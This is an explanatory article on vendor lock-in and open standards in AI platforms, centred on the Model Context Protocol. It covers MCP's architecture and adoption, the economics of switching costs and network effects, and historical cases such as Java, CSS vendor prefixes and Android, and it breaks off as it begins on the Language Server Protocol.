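# Vendor lock-in and open standards in AI platforms

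## What are open standards, lock-in and neutral protocols in AI?

An open standard is a published set of technical rules that anyone may follow, so that products from different companies work together. Lock-in occurs when switching costs (the money, time and performance lost by changing supplier) keep a customer with a company it would otherwise leave. Open standards should weaken lock-in, because a customer whose suppliers all follow the same rules can replace one with another. The best-known open standard in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange, and MCP governs the messages between an AI assistant and the outside software it uses. A protocol is neutral if it favours no supplier. Neutral rules can still produce unequal results, and small examples of this are easy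 to find.

Suppose a small company sells invoicing software and writes a program that lets AI assistants look up invoices and issue new ones. The program follows MCP, so the company expects it to work everywhere. It should work in the Claude Desktop app on every subscription plan, going by the terms in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In May 2026, however, ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans could have used it only to look up invoices. *How to Test Your MCP Server with ChatGPT* (Tiwari, 2026) explained that these subscribers could connect their own MCP programs only to read data, and that writing data required a Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace. The invoicing company could not have fixed this in its own code, because the limit lay in OpenAI's plans. By September 2026, OpenAI was bringing full MCP support to ChatGPT, including tools that take actions, according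 to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), a post by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol.

ChatGPT also offers developers some functions that the shared rules do not cover. OpenAI's *MCP Apps in ChatGPT* advises getting the standard version working first, then using these functions only for what the shared rules lack. A developer who ignores this advice ends up with a tool that works fully in ChatGPT and less well in Claude. Sometimes a tool's maker limits it to certain AI applications. *Figma (Oficial)*, a public directory's copy of the guide to the design company Figma's server, labels one tool "specific clients only".

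### How a model uses a tool

A language model on its own produces only text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MCP*). Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to models through a model API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send text to the provider's computers and receive the model's reply. To do anything beyond writing, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its inputs. The developer's program runs the function and returns the result to the model. An agent is a program that repeats this cycle, called the agent loop, until the task is done.

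Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the MCP documentation, distinguishes hosts, servers and clients. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or ChatGPT. The server is the program that offers tools, like the invoicing program above. The client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host connected to six servers normally runs six clients. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) observe in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that developers often say "client" when they mean the whole application, and Anthropic's launch post did the same.

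Take a customer who asks an assistant whether a certain bill is unpaid.

1. The client sends the server a request for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs.
2. The host gives this list to the model along with the customer's question.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The host passes the choice to the right client, which sends the server a "tools/call" message. The sample message in the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters".
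5. The server does the work and replies. The host can then add the reply to the text in front of the model, which writes its answer.

Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) defines resources as read-only data, such as files or logs, and prompts as reusable templates for instructions.

The model and the server communicate only through the host, which sends the conversation to the model, finds the tool requests in the reply and turns them into MCP messages. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes this process in detail. In the best-known assistants, the same company makes the host and the model. A server's author can follow every rule of the protocol and still depend on what that company chooses to pass along.

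### The problem MCP solves

Without a shared protocol, connecting M applications to N tools takes M×N custom connections, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the rules once, which takes M+N implementations. For 5 applications and 20 tools, that is 25 implementations instead of 100 connections. A sixth application would need one implementation instead of 20 connections, so newcomers have a lot to gain. The saving depends on there being several applications. One application with 20 tools needs 20 custom connections without the protocol and 21 implementations with it, so a protocol that only its inventor's assistant supported would save no work. The saving also shrinks if tools need special handling for each assistant, and if every tool does, the work rises back towards 100.

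### Specifications, software and standards

A protocol's specification is its written rules. A reference implementation is working software, usually from the originator (the company that started the standard), that others take as the model of how the rules should work in practice. Majeed and colleagues treat Claude Desktop as the reference implementation for MCP hosts. An SDK, or software development kit, is a library that developers can use instead of writing the protocol code themselves. MCP does not require one, but in a sample of 1,723 MCP applications from GitHub, a code-hosting site, Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% used an official SDK and 18.9% had a custom client layer. The applications that use an official SDK follow the protocol as the SDK implements it, including any mistakes.

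A conformance suite is a set of tests that checks whether software follows the specification. The tests need to check more than the form of messages, because a well-formed message can still break the rules. *MCPGuard* (2026), a study of errors in the official MCP SDKs, uses the example of sampling, in which a server asks the host to run its model on the server's behalf. The server may send this request only to a client that has declared support for sampling.

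An extension is an optional addition to a protocol that works only if both sides support it. In November 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) used the project's blog to describe a draft extension for sending files to and from servers. A server marks an input as a file, and a client that supports the extension uploads the file directly. A client without it ignores the mark and treats the input as ordinary data. In that case, the server should hide the tool or offer another route, such as a link to a file already online. Two products can therefore both comply with MCP and still differ in what their users can do.

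People use the word "standard" for several different things. A formal standard comes from a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes it after a set procedure of drafts, comments and approval. A de facto standard becomes one through use alone. For example, many companies have copied the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, through which programs send conversations to OpenAI's models. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison counted "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations" and wished for a written specification with a set of compliance tests. Open-source code is software whose licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. The payments company Block's agent, goose, is open source, but nobody has to treat it as a standard. MCP combines a written specification with open-source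 SDKs, and it owes its standing mostly to how quickly Anthropic's rivals adopted it.

### A short history of MCP

OpenAI had tackled a similar problem in 2023 with function calling and ChatGPT plug-ins, but connectors built for these worked only with OpenAI's products. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released MCP, which its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had created. The release included the specification and its SDKs, ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and support in Claude Desktop, the first product to use the standard.

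Four months later, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, backed MCP. On 26 March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people love MCP" and promised support across OpenAI's products, in a post that *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reproduces. Google followed in April. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up within the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, and developers were downloading its Python and TypeScript SDKs over 97 million times a month. The current specification, the fifth, is called 2026-07-28 after its release date. It no longer requires servers to remember earlier requests. The maintainers plan to release the next one on 30 March 2027.

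The table lists these events alongside monthly downloads of the TypeScript SDK. The download figures come from *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), whose November 2026 update uses the package registry's public counts.

| Month | Event | TypeScript SDK downloads that month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | 13,822 |
| April 2025 | Google follows OpenAI in adopting it | 4,212,709 |
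| December 2025 | Anthropic gives it to the foundation | 38,516,712 |
| July 2026 | The 2026-07-28 specification comes out | 202,755,593 |
| October 2026 | Latest full month | 295,595,332 |

With the Python SDK added, total downloads reached about 656 million in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, and the official registry listed 64,935 servers. These numbers overstate how many people use MCP, because automated build systems often download the same library again on each run, and a registry entry may be an experiment that nobody uses. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) found 148,919 distinct code repositories in a June 2026 search, but only 33,319 were left after they removed empty, inactive and toy projects. In 93.7% of those, developers were using MCP to build something else. The rest studied, tested, secured or extended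 the protocol itself.

MCP use has grown at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. Claude's connector directory grew from more than 75 connectors in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put its daily users in the millions. The two companies' figures cannot be compared because the foundation published no absolute number for ChatGPT, and neither figure gives a provider's share of all MCP traffic.

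Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and OpenAI's AGENTS.md are also shared formats, like MCP. A2A, which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. AGENTS.md is a convention for a text file in a software project that holds instructions for coding agents, and more than 60,000 projects have adopted it.

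### Who may change it, who may implement it, who can leave

Arguments about whether a protocol is open tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

Control over a standard includes the power to change its text. Anyone may bring an idea for MCP to one of its working groups, but a working group or the core maintainers must sponsor a proposal for formal review. The core maintainers also help decide what goes into each release. Governance covers the seats those maintainers hold and the foundation above them.

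Anyone may implement MCP, with or without the official SDK. Developers do use that freedom, and the sample from Majeed and colleagues includes applications with home-made clients.

The cost of leaving a supplier depends on the customer as much as on the protocol. The invoicing company can offer its server to any host that supports MCP. But a customer who has spent a year on one assistant may have instructions tuned to its model and staff used to features that no other host has. That customer may find leaving expensive even though every message between the assistant and the server follows the open protocol.

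How open an interface is doesn't always determine how easily a customer can switch suppliers. OpenAI alone decides how its Chat Completions API works, and there was no neutral specification when Willison asked for one. But so many companies have copied the format that a developer can often point a program at another supplier and fix what breaks. MCP has a written specification and a foundation behind it, but a customer can't tell from either how hard it would be to change assistants.

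## How can an open interface leave its users locked in?

An open interface such as MCP removes only part of the work of changing suppliers. The rest still costs customers money, so their current supplier can charge more than an equally good rival that uses the same interface.

### How much extra a supplier can charge

Take a customer that sends N calls a year to a supplier's AI model, and suppose that moving to an equal rival would cost S, paid once. If the current supplier charges m more per call than the rival, staying costs the customer an extra m × N over the year. A customer who looks one year ahead will stay as long as m × N is less than S, so the highest premium per call is:

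m = S / N

The table applies this to a customer making 2 million calls a year. The dollar figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Switching cost (S) | Highest premium per call (S/N) |
|---|---|---|
| No shared protocol | $60,000 | 3 cents |
| Shared protocol | $40,000 | 2 cents |
| Shared protocol and a provider-specific feature | $70,000 | 3.5 cents |

A shared protocol lets the customer keep its tool connections when it changes suppliers, which cuts the cost of switching by $20,000. The customer then adopts a feature that works only, or works best, with its current supplier. The feature is worth 1 cent per call, or $20,000 a year, but replacing it would take $30,000 of rework. The supplier can now charge more than it could before the protocol existed.

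The 3.5 cents assumes that the rival has an equivalent feature that works differently. If the rival has nothing like it, a customer who leaves also gives up the 1 cent of benefit, and the ceiling rises to 4.5 cents. *Recognizing Lock-In*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same sum as a rule of thumb, in which the profit from a customer equals the total switching costs, including the new supplier's, plus any advantage in quality or cost. In the slides' example, changing internet provider costs a customer $50 in trouble and costs the new provider $25. A provider that expects to earn $100 from the customer can cover the full $75 and still profit, but one that expects to earn $70 would lose money, so the customer stays with the current provider.

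S/N is the ceiling on the premium for one year, and a supplier can't charge that much for long. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, calculated the lasting premium for internet providers in perfect competition. Each provider attracts new customers with a discount equal to the switching cost s, then recovers it through a markup on every month's price. Because competition leaves no profit overall, the markup only has to repay the discount with interest, which comes to r/(1+r) × s a month, where r is the monthly interest rate. The formula also works with yearly figures, so at 10% interest, a $60,000 switching cost supports a permanent premium of about $5,450 a year, or 0.27 cents a call for the customer in the table. In an example from a Tuck School of Business glossary, a phone company whose customers face a $100 switching cost can raise its price until all the future premiums together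 are worth $99 today. A supplier can collect the money quickly or slowly, but if the total exceeds the switching cost, the customer has a reason to leave.

Economists have estimated switching costs in ordinary markets, mostly from prices and purchase records. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this research, cites estimates of 4.12% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers and $3.43 for American households changing their breakfast cereal. The cereal figure is higher than the price of any brand in the study. Changing cereal takes no work, so the estimate probably reflects habit and taste. Farrell and Klemperer also point out that these studies assume customers ignore future prices, so the exact sizes deserve little trust.

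### Network effects, and why a company would open its interface

Switching costs tie together one customer's purchases over time, while network effects tie together the purchases of different customers, because a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each one is more useful when more people have them. Computers have an indirect effect because more companies write software for the kinds that many people own. AI assistants also have indirect effects, because developers prefer to build tools for assistants with many users, and users prefer assistants with many tools.

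The size of a product's network depends on which other products it is compatible with. A record player of any brand could play any stereo record, so all owners of record players belonged to one network. Quadraphonic (four-channel) discs worked only on players that used the same technology, so their owners were split among several smaller networks. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value to that customer on its own and v(y) is the value of a network expected to have y users. If two companies have 8 million and 2 million users, y is 8 million and 2 million when their products are incompatible, and 10 million for both when they are compatible. Compatibility makes the small company's network five times as large and the large company's a quarter larger, so the large company loses its advantage in network size.

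Katz and Shapiro concluded that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Companies with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Customers also have to guess how large each network will become. If most expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the seller may dominate for that reason alone.

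A large company can prevent compatibility by refusing to agree to a joint standard, which needs every company's consent. It has less power to stop an adapter, which one company can build alone. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's, without needing IBM's agreement. Katz and Shapiro noted that patent and copyright law helps determine which of these routes a small company can take.

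Customers can also get stuck as a group. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied what happens when a new standard competes with one that already has an installed base, meaning the people who own compatible products. The first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a better standard may fail because nobody wants to go first. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They also described excess momentum, in which newcomers may rush to a new standard and strand the existing users.

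A leading company needs a reason to open its interface. Varian gives one in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, using an equation from *Information Rules*, his book with Shapiro, in which a company's value is its share of the industry times the industry's total value. Suppose a company has 80% of a $10 billion market, so its part is worth $8 billion. If opening the interface cuts its share to 30% but the market grows to $30 billion, its part rises to $9 billion and opening pays. If the market grows only to $20 billion, its part falls to $6 billion. The Bell System seems to have judged that opening would not pay in the 1890s, when it refused rival phone companies access to its new long-distance service.

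A company that opened its interface when it was small, to share in a larger network, has less to gain from keeping it open once its own network is the largest.

An open interface therefore reduces lock-in from network effects much more than lock-in from switching costs. A tool built for one assistant adds to the value of every assistant that uses the interface. But the interface does much less about the work a customer has put into a particular supplier. That remaining work is S, and a supplier that wants to keep its customers can add to it in several ways.

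### Three ways to keep control of an open interface

A company can lock users in by extending an open interface. It follows the shared rules and adds functions of its own, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, the common network starts to divide again, and the extended part belongs to the company that wrote the extension. In the table, this raises a single customer's switching cost from $40,000 to $70,000. Accounts of how companies captured Java, web browsers or Android usually focus on moves of this kind. This can work without anyone breaking a rule, and each customer who adopts an extension may be making a sensible choice.

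A company can also lock users into an open interface by owning the products they need to use it. Economists call two products complements if each is worth more with the other, like a computer and its software. Varian explains the incentive with a problem that the French economist Cournot solved in 1838. Suppose an AI model sells for p₁ dollars, the tool that goes with it sells for p₂ dollars, and neither costs anything to produce. If the pair were free, 10,000 customers would take it, and 1,000 of them would drop out for each dollar of the combined price.

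- If the tool costs $4, the model's owner does best by charging $3. The pair costs $7, so 3,000 customers buy it and the owner earns $9,000.
- If competition among toolmakers pushes the tool's price to zero, the owner does best by charging $5. The pair costs $5, so 5,000 customers buy it and the owner earns $25,000.

In the second case, customers pay less and the model's owner earns nearly three times as much, while the toolmakers earn nothing. An open interface on the tool side is a good way to create that competition, which is why a company can sincerely support open standards for products it doesn't sell. Ford and General Motors did this with car parts. They at first ignored the standards that smaller carmakers were drawing up, but had joined the effort by the late 1920s. According to Varian, they began with products that other companies made, such as tyres and petroleum products.

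Customers benefit from cheap complements, but they can become locked in when rivals can't supply the part those complements connect to. MacKie-Mason and Netz's *Manipulating interface standards as an anticompetitive strategy* describes what it calls a one-way interface standard, in which a company places an extra layer between two components and publishes the rules for only one side of it. The paper's main example is the Accelerated Graphics Port, a connection for graphics cards that Intel designed in 1996. Intel published what graphics card makers needed, and compatible cards were on sale by March 1997. It did not publish the software specification needed by makers of chipsets, which link the processor to the rest of the computer. Those companies had to work around the gap, and one early product crashed with some processors. For more than two years, Intel was the only supplier of chipsets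 that worked with both the new port and its Pentium II processor.

MCP is somewhat similar, with the assistant as the layer in the middle. But anyone may build another assistant and connect it to a different company's model, a freedom Intel's competitors did not have. The comparison fits best where a tool's maker wants to reach the users of one assistant, because only that assistant's owner controls access to it.

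A company can also own part of the interface itself. Rambus, which designs memory technology, joined an industry committee on memory chips in 1992 and left in 1996. It then amended its patent applications to cover the technology in the committee's standard, obtained the patents, and demanded payment from the manufacturers. MacKie-Mason and Netz treat this as a possible case of manipulation, but they report that most rulings up to 2004 went in Rambus's favour because the judges read the committee's disclosure rules narrowly.

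A company can also lock in users of an open interface by moving faster than its competitors can follow. Varian observes that a leader with a proprietary standard may change its technology often to keep imitators behind, which also pushes existing customers to upgrade. This tactic also works with an open standard if one company knows about changes in advance. USB 2.0, the standard for connecting devices such as printers to computers, came out in April 2000. Computer makers also needed a second specification, which belonged to Intel, and its final version appeared two years later. NEC, a member of the group that controlled USB, announced a working controller fifteen days before the group released the standard. No company outside the group released one until May 2002. MacKie-Mason and Netz call this putting competitors on a treadmill, and they think a lead of a few months can be enough in an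 industry with short product cycles.

The speed of new releases also changes the sums for the customer in the table. If a rival copies the 1-cent feature after six months, the supplier's advantage is worth $10,000 and then ends. If the supplier releases a new 1-cent feature every six months, the advantage never ends, because each copy arrives just as the next feature does. The customer gets real improvements throughout, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the supplier is locking customers in or simply doing better work.

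MacKie-Mason and Netz argue that a group can misuse a standard if its members are strong enough to get the industry to adopt what they write and can keep viable competitors out of the decisions. They treat Rambus as an exception to the second condition, since the committee in that case was open to the whole industry. A company needs only a popular product, not control over the standard, to extend an interface or outpace rivals, so neutral governance offers limited protection against either.

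### The case that lock-in does little harm

Suppliers compete hard for customers they expect to keep, and the low early prices that result can make up for higher prices later. Farrell and Klemperer show this with two equal suppliers and one customer who buys in two periods. Suppose either supplier spends $100,000 a year to serve the customer, and switching would cost the customer $60,000. In the second year, the current supplier can charge just under $160,000. Both suppliers expect this, so they bid the first year's price down to $40,000. The customer pays $200,000 over two years, the same as it would with no switching cost. This holds even if the customer doesn't foresee the second-year price, because the suppliers do.

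The result depends on assumptions that often fail. Suppliers may spend the expected profit on marketing, which doesn't benefit customers. Low prices followed by high ones also lead customers to buy too much early and too little later. When there are network effects, early adopters may get the discounts while companies that arrive after the market has settled pay for them. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them, and that companies probably choose incompatibility too often. Varian is a little less concerned, and points out that a cheap printer with expensive ink is a good deal for someone who prints very little.

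The ceiling is also hard to reach in practice. A supplier that charges everyone the same price can't raise it for captive customers without driving away new ones. Farrell and Klemperer find that in such markets the company with the most captive customers has the strongest reason to keep its price high, which makes it easier for small entrants to win new customers. This constraint protects new customers better than existing ones, and it is weaker for large contracts with individually negotiated prices.

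A stronger defence of provider-specific features is that many useful functions start out as one company's extension. The customer in the table gains $20,000 a year from a feature that adds $30,000 to the cost of leaving. If the supplier doesn't raise its price, the customer is ahead after eighteen months, even if it then moves and pays for all the rework. Waiting for every supplier to agree on a common version could easily take longer. MacKie-Mason and Netz, though critics of closed interfaces, accept that competition between complete, incompatible systems can bring more variety and more invention. They mention the NeXT computer of the late 1980s. Its maker designed both the machine and its operating system, and its software later became the basis of Apple's.

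A common standard can also hold back improvements through the inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. Platform owners face a related timing problem. Parker and Van Alstyne (2008), in *Managing Platform Ecosystems*, argue that an owner who builds new functions into the platform early drives outside developers away, while one who does so late slows the platform's growth. Banning extensions would therefore be a poor remedy for lock-in. It matters more whether the shared specification later adopts an extension. If it does, rivals can support the extension in the same form, and most of the customer's $30,000 exit cost disappears. If the extension stays private, the customer still faces that cost years later, when the feature is no longer new.

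Customers can also protect themselves by using more than one supplier. In his strategy lecture slides *Managing Lock-In*, Varian (1998) advises buyers to bargain before they commit, keep a second source, keep their data under their own control and move some parts of the business. Suppose the customer with a $60,000 switching cost spends $45,000 on a version of its system that runs on a second supplier's model. A full move would then cost only another $15,000, and the ceiling on the premium would fall from 3 cents to 0.75 cents. But the customer has paid most of the switching cost in advance and must keep the second version up to date. For a small customer, that may cost more than the premium it prevents. A large one may want a second supplier anyway, in case the main one has an outage.

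Some economists doubt that lock-in is as common as this literature suggests. The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat better layouts only because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that story in 1990 and have also criticised the theory behind it. They argue that some supposed network externalities are ordinary price changes, which move money between people without wasting any, and that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the others. Spulber similarly argues that lock-in to a technology disappears when consumers can coordinate their choices and products work together.

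These objections are mostly about whole markets that get stuck with a poor technology. A single customer can face a $60,000 bill for leaving even if the market chose well. The argument about contracts does apply to that customer, who could in principle settle future prices and exit terms before signing. But Farrell and Klemperer note that contracts often cover only the present. A customer can agree on a price per call for three years but can't easily agree on terms for features that don't exist yet, and those features may be what makes leaving expensive.

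## How did earlier shared interfaces become tied to one company, or avoid it?

In 1996, the computer maker Sun Microsystems licensed its programming language, Java, to Microsoft on terms meant to apply to every future version. Sun sued nineteen months later over features Microsoft had added and one it had left out.

Four other interfaces with public rules or public code have a similar history: CSS (the web's styling language), Google's Android, Microsoft's Language Server Protocol, and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many computers). In some cases a company gained its advantage by changing the interface, and in others by owning something people needed alongside it. The second kind of advantage has been harder to remove.

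### Java

Sun designed Java so that a programmer could write a program once and run it on any computer. A compiler turns the program into intermediate code, which can run on Windows, a Mac or any other system that has a Java virtual machine. Sun published the specification and a set of compatibility tests, and licensed Java's source code to companies including Apple, IBM, Netscape and Microsoft. Microsoft had reason to be wary, because people who can run their programs anywhere have less need of Windows. It also controlled the copy of Java that most people would receive, which came with Windows 98 and Internet Explorer 4.0.

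Sun's agreement with Microsoft let Microsoft modify Java and add its own packages under agreed names, according to the judge in their later lawsuit (Whyte, 1998, *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*). Each new version of a browser or operating system that contained Java had to pass Sun's tests before release, but a compiler only had to include a mode in which it could pass.

Microsoft's version departed from Sun's in three ways:

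- It left out the Java Native Interface (JNI), which connects a Java program to code written for one kind of computer. Programmers need such a connection when Java lacks a function they want. Microsoft offered its own methods, and Sun said that programs using them ran properly only on Microsoft's virtual machine.
- It added two keywords to the language, "delegate" and "multicast". Other companies' compilers reported errors when they met them.
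- It added instructions that programmers wrote inside comments, which compilers normally ignore. Such a program seemed fine until someone ran it on Sun's virtual machine, where it produced an error message instead of calling the Windows function.

Microsoft answered that programmers could switch the additions off, that it had publicised them, and that anyone writing portable code would avoid them. The evidence partly supported this, and Whyte accepted that a program without the additions worked with any compatible compiler and virtual machine. He still thought Sun was likely to win, but its case was clearer on the missing JNI than on the additions, because the sentence about a "mode" could be read either way.

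Whyte ordered Microsoft to comply in November 1998, and Microsoft needed only a few weeks to add JNI. In August 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Sun would probably prevail on the contract but cancelled the order. Whyte had presumed irreparable harm, as courts then did in copyright cases, without first deciding whether the compatibility terms limited the licence itself or were separate promises. Breaking a separate promise would be only a breach of contract, for which courts didn't presume irreparable harm. In 2000 Whyte reinstated the order under unfair-competition law, requiring Microsoft to support some features of Sun's Java and warn developers when they used proprietary ones (Directions on Microsoft, 2000).

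Sun and Microsoft settled their Java lawsuit on 23 January 2001. Microsoft (2001) said it paid Sun $20 million, gave up its licence and kept the right to ship its existing products for seven years. In an announcement carried by Scoop as *Sun, Microsoft Settle Lawsuit*, Sun called this a victory for Java's integrity and stressed that any future version would have to pass Sun's tests. According to eWeek's *Sun Declares Victory* (2001), Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing and stressed its freedom to build competing technology.

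Both descriptions were fair. Sun kept Java from splitting into incompatible versions, but Microsoft's implementation stayed at version 1.1.4 while Sun was offering 1.3. Microsoft put its effort into a rival platform, .NET, whose main language, C#, has "delegate" as a keyword.

In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the trial judge found that Microsoft had intended its version of Java to be incompatible with others. In June 2001, however, an appeals court held that a monopolist may build an incompatible product, and Microsoft's Java virtual machine was faster than its rivals. The court did find that Microsoft had acted unlawfully by misleading developers about how portable their programs would be and by signing deals that steered software companies to its version. A company in Microsoft's position could therefore extend an interface if it was honest about compatibility and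 left its partners free to choose.

### Web browsers

Cascading Style Sheets (CSS) is the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages. A World Wide Web Consortium working group that includes browser makers writes its specification. Browser makers wanted to try new features before the group had finished standardising them, so each added its own prefix to the name of the experimental version. WebKit, the open-source engine inside Apple's Safari and, at the time, Google's Chrome, used "-webkit-". Mozilla's Firefox used "-moz-", Microsoft used "-ms-" and Opera used "-o-". The standard, unprefixed name was supposed to replace them all.

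After the iPhone made WebKit the dominant engine on phones, many developers wrote only the "-webkit-" version of CSS features. Other browsers ignored those lines even when they supported the same feature under another name. Opera gave the example of white text on a coloured background set only by a "-webkit-" line, which made the text invisible in Opera.

Microsoft at first resisted copying the names. According to Mozilla Wiki's *Platform/Layout/CSS Compatibility* (2012), it announced support for one of them in its mobile browser in May 2010 and withdrew it a day later after developers complained. A Microsoft representative later said the company had asked for the feature to be standardised, but that this hadn't happened.

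In February 2012, Mozilla, Opera and Microsoft told the CSS Working Group that they could no longer avoid supporting names with the "-webkit-" prefix (*Minutes and Resolutions Paris F2F Monday Morning 2012-02-06*, 2012). Opera's representative estimated that several percent of the top 1,000 websites used the prefix with no alternative for other browsers. Opera's 15 to 20 developer relations staff spent much of their time asking sites to fix this, and they couldn't keep up. Mozilla's representative complained that even well-known advocates of web standards taught the "-webkit-" versions in their talks.

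The objections came mostly from the group's two chairs. Peter Linss of Hewlett-Packard predicted that temporary support would become permanent, as had happened with an earlier compatibility measure he had helped build. Daniel Glazman asked why WebKit's makers would help standardise features that gave them such an advantage. Apple's representative replied that he knew of no reason not to, and that the most troublesome feature had been overlooked. The group argued for three days and on a conference call without reaching a consensus, according to the CSS Working Group's *CSS3 Values and Units Last Call for Comments* (2012).

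Opera went ahead that April, making the "-webkit-" names work as synonyms for 13 properties that it already supported under another name. It had picked them by studying the style sheets of 10,000 popular websites, and it hoped never to add more. In February 2013 it gave up its own engine and moved to WebKit, for reasons that went well beyond prefixes. Firefox followed in September 2016, adding support for features that Taylor (2016), a compatibility engineer at Mozilla, described as "non-standard, vendor-specific, and quite prevalent". According to *Intent to implement & ship* (Holbert, 2015), every other major modern engine already had them by then.

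Linss was right that the prefixes would be permanent. The *Compatibility* standard from WHATWG, which Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft run, now requires browsers to accept more than 50 "-webkit-" property names, and Holbert (2025) still described such features as required in practice. But copying the prefixes did what Opera wanted. A page written only for WebKit now works in Firefox, so the old prefixed code no longer keeps anyone in a particular browser.

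Browser makers also tried to prevent a repeat. The CSS Working Group's *Minutes and Resolutions San Diego F2F 2012-08-15 Wed AM I* (2012) records a rough consensus to ship experimental features only in test versions of browsers. WebKit's *Updating Our Prefixing Policy* (2016) replaced prefixes with settings that users must switch on. Developers can still try a feature, but they can't rely on it for a public site because most visitors will have it switched off.

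Apple offered useful features under a prefix, as the working group recommended. The lock-in grew as thousands of developers each saved a few minutes by leaving out the other names for those features.

### Android

Google bought the company behind Android in 2005. It publishes the source code of each new version when it is finished, and anyone may download and change it. A changed version that is developed separately is called a fork. About 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide ran Android in July 2018, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

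Android's open licence covers only the basic operating system. Google keeps its own apps and services proprietary, including the Play Store, where most people get their other apps, and a phone maker that wants them has to sign contracts with Google. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, explains why phone makers could hardly refuse. Many Android apps by other companies rely on Google's map data or on Google Play Services, a layer of Google software that handles common functions for them. A phone without Google's software therefore lacks much more than Google's own apps, and a competitor would have to rebuild all that infrastructure.

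The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, objected to three kinds of contract:

- Distribution agreements required makers to install Google Search and the Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store. The search requirement dated from at least 2011 and the Chrome one from 2012.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements stopped makers who wanted Google's apps from selling any device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. A maker with nine ordinary models that put a fork on its tenth would have put the Play Store at risk on the other nine.
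- Revenue-share agreements paid makers and phone networks part of Google's advertising income if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

The Commission thought forks were a credible threat to Google and that the second kind of contract kept them from developing. It also said that fork developers couldn't use Google's proprietary programming interfaces. An association of technology companies had complained in March 2013, and in July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion.

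Google appealed. In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about revenue sharing, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. Google said that "Android has created more choice for everyone, not less", according to BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022). Google then appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026, leaving the fine in place.

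Google had argued that users simply preferred its services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Google Android* (2026), says the lower court was entitled to find that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones, and that Google hadn't shown that preference or quality alone explained this. The judges also accepted the finding that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android.

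Google changed its European terms while the case continued. Device makers there can now install rival apps without losing the Play Store, users see a choice screen for browsers and search engines, and Google charges makers for apps it used to bundle. Google also began to let makers sell devices that run forked versions of Android in Europe alongside ordinary ones. But it still decides who may have the Play Store and Play Services, and its share of mobile searches in Europe has stayed above 90%. This suggests that removing the contract restrictions was not enough, and came too late, to bring in much competition. It doesn't show that the contracts had no effect, because seven years of default settings and habits came before the changes.

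### The Language Server Protocol

The Language Server Protocol (LSP) is the closest precedent for MCP and, according to MCP's specification, an inspiration for it. Microsoft published LSP in June 2016 with the software companies Red Hat and Codenvy. Every code editor needs to complete half-typed words, flag errors and find function definitions in many programming languages. With LSP, a separate program called a language server does this work for one language, and any editor that supports the protocol can use it. MCP saves work in the same way for AI applications and tools.

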